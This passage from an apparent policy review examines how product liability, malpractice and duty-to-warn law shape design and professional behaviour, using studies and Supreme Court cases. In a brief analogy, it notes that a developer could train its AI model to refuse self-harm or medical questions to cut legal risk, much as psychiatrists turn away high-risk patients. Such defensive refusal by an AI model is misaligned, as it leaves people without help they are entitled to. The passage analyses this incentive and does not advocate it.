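Polinsky and Shavell argue that liability deserves credit only for the safety it adds beyond what customers and regulators already demand. Companies lose sales when their products look dangerous. Audi's American sales fell by 69 percent in the late 1980s after reports that its cars accelerated suddenly. But a federal study later attributed the acceleration to driver error, so buyers may have punished Audi for a defect its cars didn't have. Looking safe can therefore help a company protect its reputation, just as it can help the company in court.

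Liability can add more to safety when buyers don't understand a danger and regulators have missed it. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones. They concede that the threat of a lawsuit might persuade the manufacturer to fit one. But a court might also overlook the shield, because it may lack the same information that buyers and regulators lack.

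They weigh these benefits against the legal costs. For every dollar that injured people receive through product liability, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Insurance would have covered some of the victims' losses anyway. They conclude that the case for product liability is weak for many widely sold products, because journalists and regulators watch them closely. They think it is stronger for products that few people buy and for harm to people who aren't the company's customers.

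Goldberg and Zipursky reply that a handful of studies with crude data is a poor reason to give up a body of law. They complain that Polinsky and Shavell test markets and regulators much less severely than they test liability. Defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the company recalled them, so customers and regulators can be slow to react. Lawsuits may alert them, because suits can uncover the story behind a danger and put it in the news. If liability and regulation do the same job, that is as much an argument for cutting regulation as for cutting liability. Goldberg and Zipursky also believe that people injured by a defective product have a right to hold its maker to account, whatever the effect on accident rates.

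They add that the studies measure the wrong thing. Before strict liability, injured people could already sue manufacturers for negligence, so the studies can show only what the stricter rule added. Polinsky and Shavell reply that if the fear of negligence suits had made products safer, a broader rule should have made them safer still, and accident rates should have reflected that. This reply is weaker for designs than for manufacturing flaws, because the risk-utility test is so close to negligence that designers may have faced little additional obligation under the stricter rule. But the number and cost of lawsuits rose enormously. If liability had a large effect on aircraft safety, a ninefold increase in its cost should have produced some measurable improvement.

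The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest. Polinsky and Shavell deny that they want to end liability for all widely sold products, and they accept that it may be more beneficial for the average product than for planes, cars and childhood vaccines. They also expect customers to react weakly when a harm is rare, appears years later or is hard to trace to the product. Many of the harms that people attribute to AI systems fit this description, so by Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, liability could be more useful there.

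Neither side has much evidence on what designers learn from lawsuits. In a 1983 study that Goldberg and Zipursky cite, George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives at large companies and found that liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, but often gave the companies no clear direction. Polinsky and Shavell distrust such surveys, noting that two from consecutive years in the 1980s produced very different results. If Eads and Reuter were right, though, designers felt strong pressure to change something without knowing what would make the product safer, and a design they could defend in court would have been an obvious choice.

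### Do lawsuits discourage research?

*Product liability, research and development, and innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending in the early 1980s. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15 percent. The effect was positive at low and moderate costs but negative at very high ones. It was also stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing methods, as one would expect if companies were worried about lawsuits over design.

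Viscusi's 2012 review stresses the negative effect and describes liability as a barrier to innovation. This reading is gloomier than the 15 percent figure warrants, because the effect turns negative only at very high liability costs. Viscusi also reports that industries with fast technological change or many patents had high liability costs for their size, and he infers that courts dislike new technology. But those costs may be high because new products cause more unexpected injuries. Companies that do a lot of research may also attract more claims because their products are new, which would make liability appear to encourage research even if it didn't. Viscusi accepts that cause and effect are hard to separate.

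Viscusi has more direct evidence that novelty is risky in court. He asked a group of state judges to choose, on behalf of a drug company, between two drugs for use in medical scans. The old drug would kill 1 patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was 1 in 150,000, but the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 50,000. The new drug would probably kill a third fewer patients, then, but it might kill twice as many. Even so, 57 percent of the judges chose the old drug. They explained that people blame a company less for a well-known danger than for a new one.

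The judges were deciding what to sell rather than ruling on a case, so the experiment doesn't measure how they would treat a defendant. But it supports the idea that a company can reasonably expect more blame for a new design, even if that design is probably safer.

### When a supplier walks away

Liability can also stop innovation at companies that nobody has sued. *When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies what happened to medical implants after Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Many of Vitek's implants had broken up inside patients. With Vitek gone, patients and their spouses filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of raw material for each implant.

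DuPont had long sold such materials with a disclaimer that they were not made for medical use and that implant makers should rely on their own medical judgment. The disclaimer often cited research on bad reactions to finished implants. This was the fourth kind of response, an unchanged product with more warnings, and for decades the industry thought it was enough. DuPont's total revenue from the jaw implants was a few thousand dollars. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

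DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, mostly because they feared lawsuits. Liability has also driven out makers of finished products. According to Viscusi, ten of the thirteen companies that made vaccines against five serious childhood diseases left the market as liability costs rose.

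Galasso and Luo explain the suppliers' decision with a simple model. A supplier makes a material at no cost and sells it to many device makers. The most that each device maker would pay is somewhere between nothing and $1, spread evenly. If each sale also brings an expected liability of *l* dollars, the most profitable price is

(1 + *l*) ÷ 2.

With no liability, the supplier charges 50 cents and half the device makers buy. If liability costs the supplier 50 cents per unit, it charges 75 cents and only a quarter buy. Once that cost reaches $1, no price makes a sale worthwhile, so the supplier leaves. It loses little by leaving if most of its revenue comes from other industries, as DuPont's did.

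Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants, the subject of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others. The decline was steeper for American companies than for foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials abroad. This difference makes it unlikely that the decline came simply from patients losing trust in implants. The suppliers' own research on these materials didn't fall.

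In 1998 Congress shielded material suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. They don't subtract the injuries those devices might have caused, so this is not the net cost of the lawsuits.

They suggest that the same thing could happen in AI and robotics, where small companies may rely on a few large suppliers and go bankrupt if something goes wrong. For example, a developer that sells access to one model to thousands of businesses might refuse to serve small medical companies, even if the model worked well for them. This would reduce the developer's legal risk without changing the model.

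### What happens while the lawsuits last?

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) studied companies sued over their own products. They followed 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020 and matched large groups of federal lawsuits with the companies' applications to sell new devices. While suits over a type of device were active, about seven years on average, the defendant was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. Competitors that sold the same type of device also slowed their applications, but by less.

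Companies might slow down because lawsuits take money and attention, or because they are waiting to see what the courts and regulators will require. They may also fear that a new design will be used as evidence against the old one, and Galasso and Luo note that lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation. The study doesn't establish how much each reason matters.

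Companies that face lawsuits may differ from others in ways that also affect their product launches. Galasso and Luo therefore used two changes that affected the chance of a lawsuit for reasons unrelated to those differences: a reporting system that kept some accident reports out of the regulator's public database, and a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that protected certain approved devices from lawsuits under state law. Both analyses confirmed the main result.

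Launches recovered soon after the litigation ended. The slowdown didn't affect other types of device, and the companies didn't file fewer patents. The devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer than the earlier ones, judging by reports of deaths and injuries. So the lawsuits seem to have temporarily reduced the number of new products but made those products safer. If so, patients were worse off while they waited for the safer devices.

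The slowdown might not be as long in software, where a developer doesn't need a regulator's approval for most changes.

Fear of lawsuits can also increase demand for new products. In a 2017 study, Galasso and Luo found that when states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, medical-device patents fell significantly compared with other states. They argue that doctors who fear being sued want devices that injure fewer patients, which gives manufacturers a reason to invent them. Here the threat of lawsuits affected the buyers of the devices rather than the makers, and it could encourage safer designs only because doctors could tell which devices were safer.

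## How did malpractice and duty-to-warn law change professionals' behaviour?

Economists have measured the effects of lawsuits more closely among doctors than among manufacturers, because states changed their malpractice rules at different times and hospital records show what doctors did and whether their patients survived. Doctors and therapists are also more like an AI system that gives advice than saw makers are. They deal with one person at a time, and if they fear a lawsuit they can add precautions or decline to help.

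Defensive practice is conduct that reduces a professional's legal exposure but does little or nothing for the person they serve. *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* describes two forms in medicine, assurance (running unnecessary tests on low-risk patients) and avoidance (staying away from high-risk patients). Assurance mostly wastes money, but avoidance can leave the people who most need help without it.

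Doctors readily admit to providing extra care to protect themselves from lawsuits. In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a survey of American neurosurgeons, 72 percent said they ordered scans solely for defensive purposes. But doctors may exaggerate because they would like malpractice law to be less strict, and the figure doesn't show what share of scans were defensive. Most estimates put the national cost of defensive medicine at $50 billion to $65 billion a year, less than 3 percent of health spending, according to *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review of Its Status and Possible Solutions*.

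That review also cites evidence that spending more protects doctors. Doctors whose hospital patients cost an average of $39,379 had a 0.3 percent chance of a claim each year, against 1.5 percent for those whose patients cost $19,725. But some of the extra care may have made patients healthier. To measure how much care is defensive, researchers have to see what happens to both spending and health when the threat of a lawsuit changes.

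### What happened when states limited damages?

In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Kessler and McClellan used records from 1984, 1987 and 1990 for every elderly patient with serious heart disease on Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older people. In those years, many states passed laws that directly reduced malpractice awards, for example by capping damages or abolishing punitive damages. These laws cut spending on the patients by 5 to 9 percent, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications.

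Kessler's *The Medical Liability System* gives unadjusted figures for heart attack patients. From 1984 to 1990, hospital spending per patient rose by 16.6 percent in states that passed such laws between 1985 and 1987, and by 23.8 percent in states that had none. The share of patients who died within a year fell by almost the same amount in both groups, 4.2 and 4.5 percentage points.

Kessler and McClellan estimated that the extra care cost more than $500,000 for each additional heart-attack patient who survived a year, though allowing for statistical error, the figure could be as low as $100,000. By a similar calculation, the general growth in heart-attack treatment during the 1980s cost about $50,000 per life saved. So the extra care may have saved a few lives, but at a much higher cost per life than other improvements in treatment.

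States that limit damages may differ from other states in ways that also affect medical spending. To check for this, the two economists looked at laws that shortened the deadline for suing. These laws shouldn't change how doctors treat elderly heart patients, whose injuries are obvious immediately, and they had no significant effect, which makes the main result more believable. But *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* notes that later studies of malpractice reforms have produced inconsistent results.

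Limits on damages also leave doctors with much to fear from lawsuits. Kessler notes that insurance covers doctors' payouts but not the wasted time, unpleasantness or harm to their reputation. Careful treatment doesn't reliably keep a doctor out of court either. Kessler cites research showing that only one in fifteen patients injured by negligence receives compensation, and that five-sixths of compensated cases show no evidence of negligence. A doctor who expects the legal system to make such mistakes has good reason to want a normal test result on file.

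### What do doctors do when patients can't sue?

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, identified a group of patients who can't sue for malpractice. They are active-duty members of the US military whom military doctors treat on base. Family members treated there can sue, and so can anyone the military sends to a civilian hospital.

To estimate the effect of legal immunity, Frakes and Gruber measured the difference between on-base and civilian care for active-duty patients, then subtracted the corresponding difference for patients who could sue in either place. They also used the closure of 15 military hospitals between 2003 and 2013. A closure made nearby patients 23 percent less likely to receive hospital care on a base, so some active-duty patients gained the right to sue for reasons unrelated to their health.

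Both methods showed that immunity reduced spending on hospital patients by around 5 percent. Patients who couldn't sue also had 22 percent less diagnostic testing, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients' health, but harm would have been hard to detect. In the 2.45 million hospital stays described in their appendix, fewer than 1 patient in 100 died within a year. Even if immunity had raised deaths by a tenth, it would have added less than one death per 1,000 stays. Among Kessler and McClellan's heart-attack patients, about 40 percent died within a year at the start of the study, so a similar proportional increase would have been easier to see. The two studies therefore support each other, although each covers an unusual group of patients.

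Military doctors are also more likely than other doctors to receive a salary. Doctors who earn a fee for each test might keep ordering tests even if nobody could sue them. Still, there are signs of defensive practice in civilian hospitals. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* found that emergency departments admitted more low-risk patients where malpractice claims were more common. But both rates fell between 2008 and 2017, so a shared trend may explain part of the link.

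### Does a custom-based rule make doctors behave alike?

Damage caps and immunity change how much a doctor stands to lose, but not the standard of care a court expects. In *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, Frakes (2013) studied a change in the standard itself. Under the "locality rule", doctors had to follow the practices of other local doctors, and a plaintiff had to find a local doctor to testify about them. Many states later switched to a national standard. If doctors follow custom because courts expect them to, their treatment decisions should have moved towards the national average after the switch.

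Frakes estimated that when states began judging doctors by national rather than local standards of care, the gap between state and national rates for various treatments and tests shrank by 30 to 50 percent. For example, if doctors perform an operation on 20 percent of patients with some condition nationally but on 30 percent in one state, a change of that size would bring the state's rate down to between 25 and 27 percent. Frakes found no accompanying change in patients' health.

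The switch also made it easier to sue, because plaintiffs no longer had to find a local doctor willing to testify against a colleague. But a greater threat of lawsuits should have pushed treatment in the same direction everywhere, not towards the national average. Frakes et al. (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, found the same pattern in county surgery rates, with a stronger effect in rural counties.

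Frakes's study supports Parchomovsky and Stein's claim that custom shapes conduct. It also shows that a custom-based rule can change what doctors do without making patients measurably healthier, which matters for proposals to judge AI developers by professional custom. The average effect on patients' health could, however, hide improvements in some states and losses in others. The study doesn't show that custom keeps out better treatments, because Frakes measured how far doctors were from the average, not how quickly they adopted new methods.

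Frakes and Jena found that liability made only a limited difference to the quality of care, and suggest that this is because courts mostly judge doctors by custom. A doctor who already follows custom gains little legal protection by providing better care, however large the damages. Frakes and Jena also found signs that doctors respond more to changes in the legal standard than to changes in the size of awards.

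Defensive habits can also become standard practice. The neurosurgeons' survey gives the example of back pain, which doctors once investigated mainly by asking questions and examining the patient. Many now order an MRI scan for fear of missing something that needs surgery. Once most doctors do this, a doctor who skips the scan departs from normal practice and is easier to sue. This explanation is plausible, but the survey didn't follow doctors over time, so it didn't measure the effect.

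### When a therapist must protect a stranger

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The campus police detained him briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her. Her parents sued the university.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the California Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that therapists have a duty to warn people whom their patients foreseeably endanger. In 1976 it broadened this into a duty to protect. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* explains that a therapist who determines that a patient is seriously dangerous must "use reasonable care to protect the intended victim", which can mean warning the victim, telling the police or putting the patient in hospital.

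A duty to warn could save a potential victim's life, but it could also keep dangerous people out of treatment. Patients who expect their therapist to call the police may hide violent thoughts or stop coming. Therapists may turn away patients who seem dangerous, or discourage them from talking about violence. The duty also covers dangers that a competent therapist would have recognised, so staying ignorant isn't a complete defence. But it is harder to prove what a therapist should have noticed than what a patient said.

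Many states passed laws to make the duty clearer. In California, therapists can limit their liability by making reasonable efforts to warn the victim and notifying the local police, according to *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute*. Both steps are easy to document. A therapist who thinks extra sessions would be safer still has a legal reason to give these warnings, even if the patient never comes back. AI developers that report threats to the police face a similar trade-off.

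### Did the duty to warn save lives?

Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, found that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims raised the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5 percent. If the rate is per 100,000 people, as usual, that is about 20 more homicides a year in a state of 5 million. Edwards compared each state's homicide rate before and after its law took effect, and used states whose laws hadn't changed to remove national trends. Edwards suggests that some patients forgo treatment that would have prevented violence. The abstract of an earlier draft, reposted by Behar (2010) in *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*, instead emphasised that therapists may avoid the most dangerous patients.

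The 5 percent estimate held up in several tests. An earlier version of the paper, Edwards (2011), *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, looked separately at killings by people who knew the victim, where a warning should matter most. It also tried dating each state's duty to warn from lower-court rulings, and examined manslaughter.

Even so, the effect seems too large. If the estimate is right, about one in every 21 homicides in states with these laws happened because of the laws. Each of those killers would have to be someone whom therapy would have stopped, but who avoided it, was less open in it or was turned away because of the law. Many killers were probably unlikely to see a therapist with or without the law.

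As with Rubin and Shepherd's study of accidental deaths, other changes may have coincided with the new laws. American homicide rates rose and fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s, and by different amounts in different states. A legislature may also have passed its law because violence was already increasing. Court rulings are less prone to this problem, because their timing depends partly on when a suitable case arrives. But there are only 50 states, so a few with unusual crime trends could strongly affect the result. The study also has no direct measure of whether patients stayed away or therapists turned them down.

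### Liability for a patient's suicide

*Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide* (Dillbary, Edwards and Vars, 2018) used a similar method to study suicide. Courts traditionally refused to hold doctors liable for a patient's suicide, because they regarded the patient's own act as the cause of death. About half the states still follow this rule. Others allow suits against psychiatrists only, or against all doctors.

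A study of all 50 states from 1981 to 2013 found that suicides rose by 9.3 percent in states that made only psychiatrists liable. Liability for other doctors reduced suicides by 10.7 percent. The study's explanation is that psychiatrists can choose not to treat people at high risk of suicide. Other doctors can't easily avoid such patients, so they protect themselves by providing better care.

Liability can give a psychiatrist a reason to turn away a suicidal patient whom treatment would help. Suppose treatment would cut the patient's risk of suicide from 4 percent to 2 percent. A psychiatrist who accepts the patient takes on a 2 percent chance of a death that could lead to a lawsuit. One who declines takes on almost no legal risk, even though the patient is then twice as likely to die by suicide. An AI developer has the same option if it can train its model to refuse questions about self-harm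 or medicine.

The exact numbers are less certain than the explanation. Another abstract of the same article gives the increase as 12.8 percent, or 16.8 percent after adjusting for other differences between states, so the estimate depends heavily on how the researchers calculate it. As with homicide, something else may have changed in the same states at the same time. The researchers also use the number of suicides, rather than records of whom psychiatrists accepted, to infer that psychiatrists avoided risky patients.

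Dillbary and colleagues suggest that states should keep or restore the traditional rule for mental health specialists. That would remove a reason for specialists to turn suicidal patients away, but also a legal reason to treat carefully the ones they accept. If liability makes other doctors provide better care, it might do the same for psychiatrists who had less freedom to choose their patients.

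## What happens to design when obeying regulations is a defence?

Exempting a whole profession from lawsuits removes good incentives along with bad ones. A narrower approach is a compliance defence, which lets a defendant reduce or escape liability by showing that it met a regulation or standard. Unlike a custom, which competitors create by copying each other, a regulation comes from an agency that may have studied the danger. The effect on design depends on how good the regulation is and how much protection compliance gives.

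The weakest version of the defence treats compliance only as evidence of care. This is the ordinary American rule, set out in section 4 of the 1998 Restatement. Under this rule, a product that breaks a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses. The jury can consider compliance, but may still find a compliant product defective.

A stronger version is a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes the design is safe unless the plaintiff proves otherwise. Texas gives this protection to manufacturers that met a mandatory federal safety standard. The plaintiff can overcome it by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the company withheld information from the regulator. Plaintiffs in most states already have to prove a defect, so the main change is that they must also challenge the standard.

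The strongest version of the defence bars the lawsuit completely. This often happens through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, including state lawsuits. Congress can write preemption into a statute, or a court can infer it when a state lawsuit conflicts with a federal rule.

### When does federal law block a lawsuit?

In 1992 Alexis Geier hit a tree in a 1987 Honda Accord and was seriously hurt. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and she sued Honda for not fitting one. The federal rule for that year required "passive restraints", such as airbags or automatic belts, in only 10 percent of a manufacturer's new cars, and it let the manufacturer choose the type. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc* (2000), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that federal law blocked her suit, even though the statute said that meeting a federal standard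 "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law".

They reasoned that the Department of Transportation had wanted a mix of devices. In the 1970s it had let manufacturers fit a device that stopped a car from starting until the occupants buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress barred the department from requiring or accepting it. The department feared a similar backlash if every car had to have an airbag. Airbags would also add about $320 to the price of a car and could injure children, so the department wanted time to compare and improve the alternatives. A state rule requiring airbags in every similar car would have defeated that plan.

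Airbags went on to save thousands of lives, as Tatel (2004) noted in a later appeal-court opinion, so the department may have been too cautious. But the Supreme Court cited 158 deaths that airbags had caused by April 2000. A slow start may have prevented more such deaths, though earlier airbags would also have saved lives.

The court limited this ruling in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a head-on crash while wearing a lap belt in the rear aisle seat of a minivan. Two family members wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. The regulation allowed either belt in her seat, but the court let the suit proceed. The department had allowed the lap belt because it doubted that the better belt was worth its cost, not because it wanted a mix of belts. Many federal safety rules involve a judgment about cost, and if each of them blocked lawsuits, an agency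 could hardly set a standard that was only a minimum.

A 1976 federal statute preempts state safety requirements for medical devices that differ from the federal ones or add to them. *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery. His doctor had inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above its rated limit of 8, and the label advised against using it in arteries like his. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury verdict against the design would count as a state requirement, so the statute barred the claim.

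The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had put the catheter through premarket approval, its most demanding review, which takes an average of 1,200 hours per application. The agency weighs a device's benefits against its risks, but the court wrote that a jury "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design", because the patients who benefited are not in court. For the same reason, a new design that is safer than a familiar one looks worse when the few people it harms sue.

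Most devices reach the market by an easier route, which requires only substantial equivalence to an older device. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to 32. The court had already ruled in 1996 that the easier review doesn't block design suits, because it is "focused on equivalence, not safety". Preemption can therefore reverse the usual legal advantage of familiar designs, because a novel device that passes the full review is protected from lawsuits that a device resembling an older one would still face. Even then, patients can sue if the manufacturer broke the federal rules.

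Congress never passed a similar clause for prescription drugs. In April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine, and a physician assistant injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan directly into her vein. Some of it reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. Giving the drug through a drip would have almost eliminated the danger. The FDA had approved the label, which warned of gangrene but not specifically of the danger of direct injection. The trial judge told the Vermont jury that it could consider the FDA's approval, but that this did not make the warnings adequate. The jury awarded Levine $7.4 million.

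In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict. An FDA regulation lets drug companies strengthen a warning before the agency approves the change, and Wyeth had reason to do so after at least 20 similar amputations. To block such a suit, a company needs "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

This gives drug companies a reason to keep looking for dangers after approval. But the regulation makes it easier to add warnings than to remove them, so labels will tend to grow, and doctors may miss the warnings that matter most. The ruling also gives companies a reason to keep records, because a company that can show that the FDA refused a warning has a defence, even if it requested the warning only because it expected a refusal. PackagingLaw's commentary on the case, *Wyeth v. Levine*, advised companies to thoroughly document their dealings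 with the agency over labels.

Makers of generic drugs must copy the brand-name label and can't strengthen it themselves, and in 2011 the court held that federal law protects them from suits like Levine's. Apart from Geier's case, companies mostly remain liable where they could have made the product safer without asking permission.

### How good does the standard have to be?

Steven Shavell explained in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) why a country might want both regulation and lawsuits. A regulator often can't tell which companies are the most dangerous, so it sets one standard for all of them. Companies know more about their own risks, so the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous ones to take more care. But lawsuits alone don't lead companies to take enough care, because some victims never sue and some companies can't afford to pay for all the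 harm they cause.

Suppose a company that spends *x* million dollars on precautions causes expected harm, in millions of dollars, of

*h* ÷ (1 + *x*),

where *h* is the harm it would cause with no precautions. One company has an *h* of 16 and another has an *h* of 100. Ideally, the first would spend $3 million and the second $9 million, for a total cost of $26 million, counting both the precautions and the remaining harm. If companies expect to pay for 64 percent of the harm they cause, the results are as follows.

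| Rule | Safer company spends | More dangerous company spends | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits only | $2.2 million | $7 million | $26.7 million |
| Best single standard, no lawsuits | $6.6 million | $6.6 million | $28.5 million |
| $3 million standard plus lawsuits | $3 million | $7 million | $26.5 million |
| $3 million standard that bars lawsuits | $3 million | $3 million | $35 million |

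Regulation and lawsuits work best together here, and the standard can be much lower than a regulator would choose without lawsuits. Shavell reaches the same conclusion. But if complying with that low standard bars lawsuits, it becomes the worst option, because the more dangerous company has no reason to exceed it. A legislature that makes compliance with an existing minimum a complete defence therefore needs to raise that minimum.

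But the table leaves out legal costs. If each dollar of compensation costs another dollar in legal expenses, lawsuits add about $10.6 million to the third row. That brings its total to $37 million, which is more than the bar costs, and makes the strict standard without lawsuits the cheapest option. So the case for a complete bar is strong when the regulator can set a good standard and lawsuits are expensive.

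A good standard can also prevent wasteful precautions. In Craswell and Calfee's model, a company might overspend on care to improve its chance in court, but a company that is already safe from lawsuits has no reason to do so. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) shows that when uncertainty about what courts will require leads companies to take too little care, a regulatory minimum can correct the problem, even if it is lower than the ideal level of care.

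Standards also go out of date. Suppose someone invents a precaution that costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of harm, but the regulation doesn't mention it. A company that expects to pay for half the harm would save $1.5 million in liability by adopting it. If a presumption lowers the company's share to a quarter, it would save only $750,000, which is less than the precaution costs, so it will leave the precaution out. Under a complete bar it would save nothing. Even the presumption, the middle version of the defence, can therefore stop a worthwhile improvement unless customers demand it or the regulator updates the standard.

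### Who improves a vaccine?

In the early 1980s lawsuits nearly ended American production of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Plaintiffs filed nine suits against its makers between 1978 and 1981, but by the middle of the decade they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

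Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. A tax, usually 75 cents per dose, pays for a fund that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove that the vaccine was defective. They must apply to the fund before bringing any sizeable suit against the manufacturer. In return, the act protects manufacturers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and came with proper warnings. Courts must presume that the warnings were proper if the manufacturer followed the federal labelling rules.

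Hannah Bruesewitz was a baby when she received Lederle's vaccine in April 1992. She began having seizures within 24 hours, and doctors later diagnosed a lasting seizure disorder and developmental delay. The compensation programme rejected her parents' claim, so they sued. They argued that Lederle kept selling a vaccine made from whole killed whooping-cough bacteria when it could have developed a safer one. The alternative was an "acellular" vaccine, which contains only purified parts of the bacteria. Japan had switched to one in 1981.

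The two sides disagreed about the word "unavoidable". The Congressional Research Service's *The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act and Preemption* explains that the act could either bar every design claim or require the manufacturer to show in each case that no alternative design would have avoided the injury. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), six U.S. Supreme Court justices chose the first reading and two dissented.

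Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that a different vaccine could always avoid a particular side effect, so the word "unavoidable" would mean nothing if plaintiffs could point to other designs. The act mentions bad manufacturing and bad warnings but not bad design. It also doesn't say how to judge an alternative design, which might be on sale abroad or exist only in a laboratory. He accepted that design suits encourage improvements and compensate the injured, but said the act did both through federal research programmes, safety monitoring and the fund. He added that manufacturers would be unlikely to return to the market if they had to finance the fund and still face the same design suits.

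Justice Sotomayor replied that this left nobody responsible for making vaccines better. The FDA decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective, not whether it is the best available design. It considers the designs that companies submit and can't withdraw a licence just because a better vaccine has become possible. Most childhood vaccines have only one or two manufacturers, so competition is weak too. Federal law therefore offered companies "only carrots and no sticks". Scalia called her doubts about federal efforts "probably questionable" but irrelevant to what Congress had decided.

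She identifies a real gap, but the history of this vaccine doesn't show that lawsuits would have filled it. Hundreds of suits in the 1980s drove manufacturers away before any had brought an acellular vaccine to the American market. The FDA approved one for older children in 1991 and for babies in 1996, after the act had reduced manufacturers' liability. But manufacturers couldn't be sure until 2011 that the act blocked design suits, so some legal pressure remained.

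The safer acellular vaccines cause fewer reactions, but their protection fades. Klein and colleagues found in *Waning Protection after Fifth Dose of Acellular Pertussis Vaccine in Children* (2012) that a child's odds of catching whooping cough rose by about 42 percent with each year after the last dose. A jury looking at one injured child could easily overlook this kind of trade-off, and that was one of Scalia's reasons for thinking that Congress had left vaccine design to experts.

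Two economic studies suggest that protection from liability did little harm. Philipson, Sun and Goldman argue in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (2009) that if the regulator already requires more safety than companies would otherwise provide, lawsuits mainly raise prices. They found evidence that the compensation programme lowered vaccine prices without making vaccines less safe. But the study covered few vaccines, so a modest change in safety would be hard to detect, and it couldn't count safer vaccines that nobody tried to develop.

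Amy Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) comes closer to measuring development. She studied three policies that made vaccines more profitable, including the 1986 protection from lawsuits, and found that they led to about 2.5 times as many new clinical trials for the vaccines they covered. The other two policies increased demand for vaccines, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of legal protection. It does suggest that manufacturers will develop new vaccines if they expect to profit, whether or not they face design suits.

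### Does approval freeze a medical device?

The protection for approved medical devices covers a device only in the form the FDA approved. A manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, and the agency is supposed to judge the change by largely the same criteria it used for the original device. While the manufacturer waits, it can keep selling the old version without facing design suits. Once the FDA approves the change, the new version has the same protection.

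A redesign therefore doesn't increase the manufacturer's liability, as it might under a rule based on custom. But it can't do much to reduce liability for the design either, because there is almost none. The company has to pay for the application and wait for an answer, and its only reward is what customers will pay for a better device. A small safety improvement that doctors would barely notice may not be worth the trouble. The same rule would be even more awkward for an AI model that is updated frequently.

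In practice, companies often change approved devices. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014), in *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices via Original and Supplement Premarket Approval Pathways*, counted 77 original approvals of devices such as pacemakers and defibrillators from 1979 to 2012. The FDA had approved 5,829 later changes to them, with a median of 50 per device, and 37 percent of those changes altered the design. So the need for permission doesn't stop companies from changing their devices, at least in a profitable and competitive market. The count leaves out improvements that companies abandoned, though, and most of the period came before the ruling in Riegel's case, when manufacturers were less sure of their protection.

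The study also raises doubts about the reason for that protection. Of 64 applications for more substantial changes that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2012, only 15 included new clinical data. The court justified blocking lawsuits by describing how rigorously the agency reviews a device, but the version that injures a patient may have been changed many times since the full review.

Galasso and Luo, who used the ruling in Riegel's case as one of their tests, found that lawsuits led to fewer but safer new devices. Protection from lawsuits may therefore lead to more new devices but reduce the pressure to make them safer.

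### What did Michigan's experiment show?

In 1996 Michigan began to bar most lawsuits over FDA-approved drugs, as long as the drug and its label matched the approval. The law made an exception for companies that had deceived the agency. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that patients could generally use the exception only if the federal government itself had found fraud, which made the protection nearly complete. Michigan repealed the law in 2023, and patients regained the right to sue the following year.

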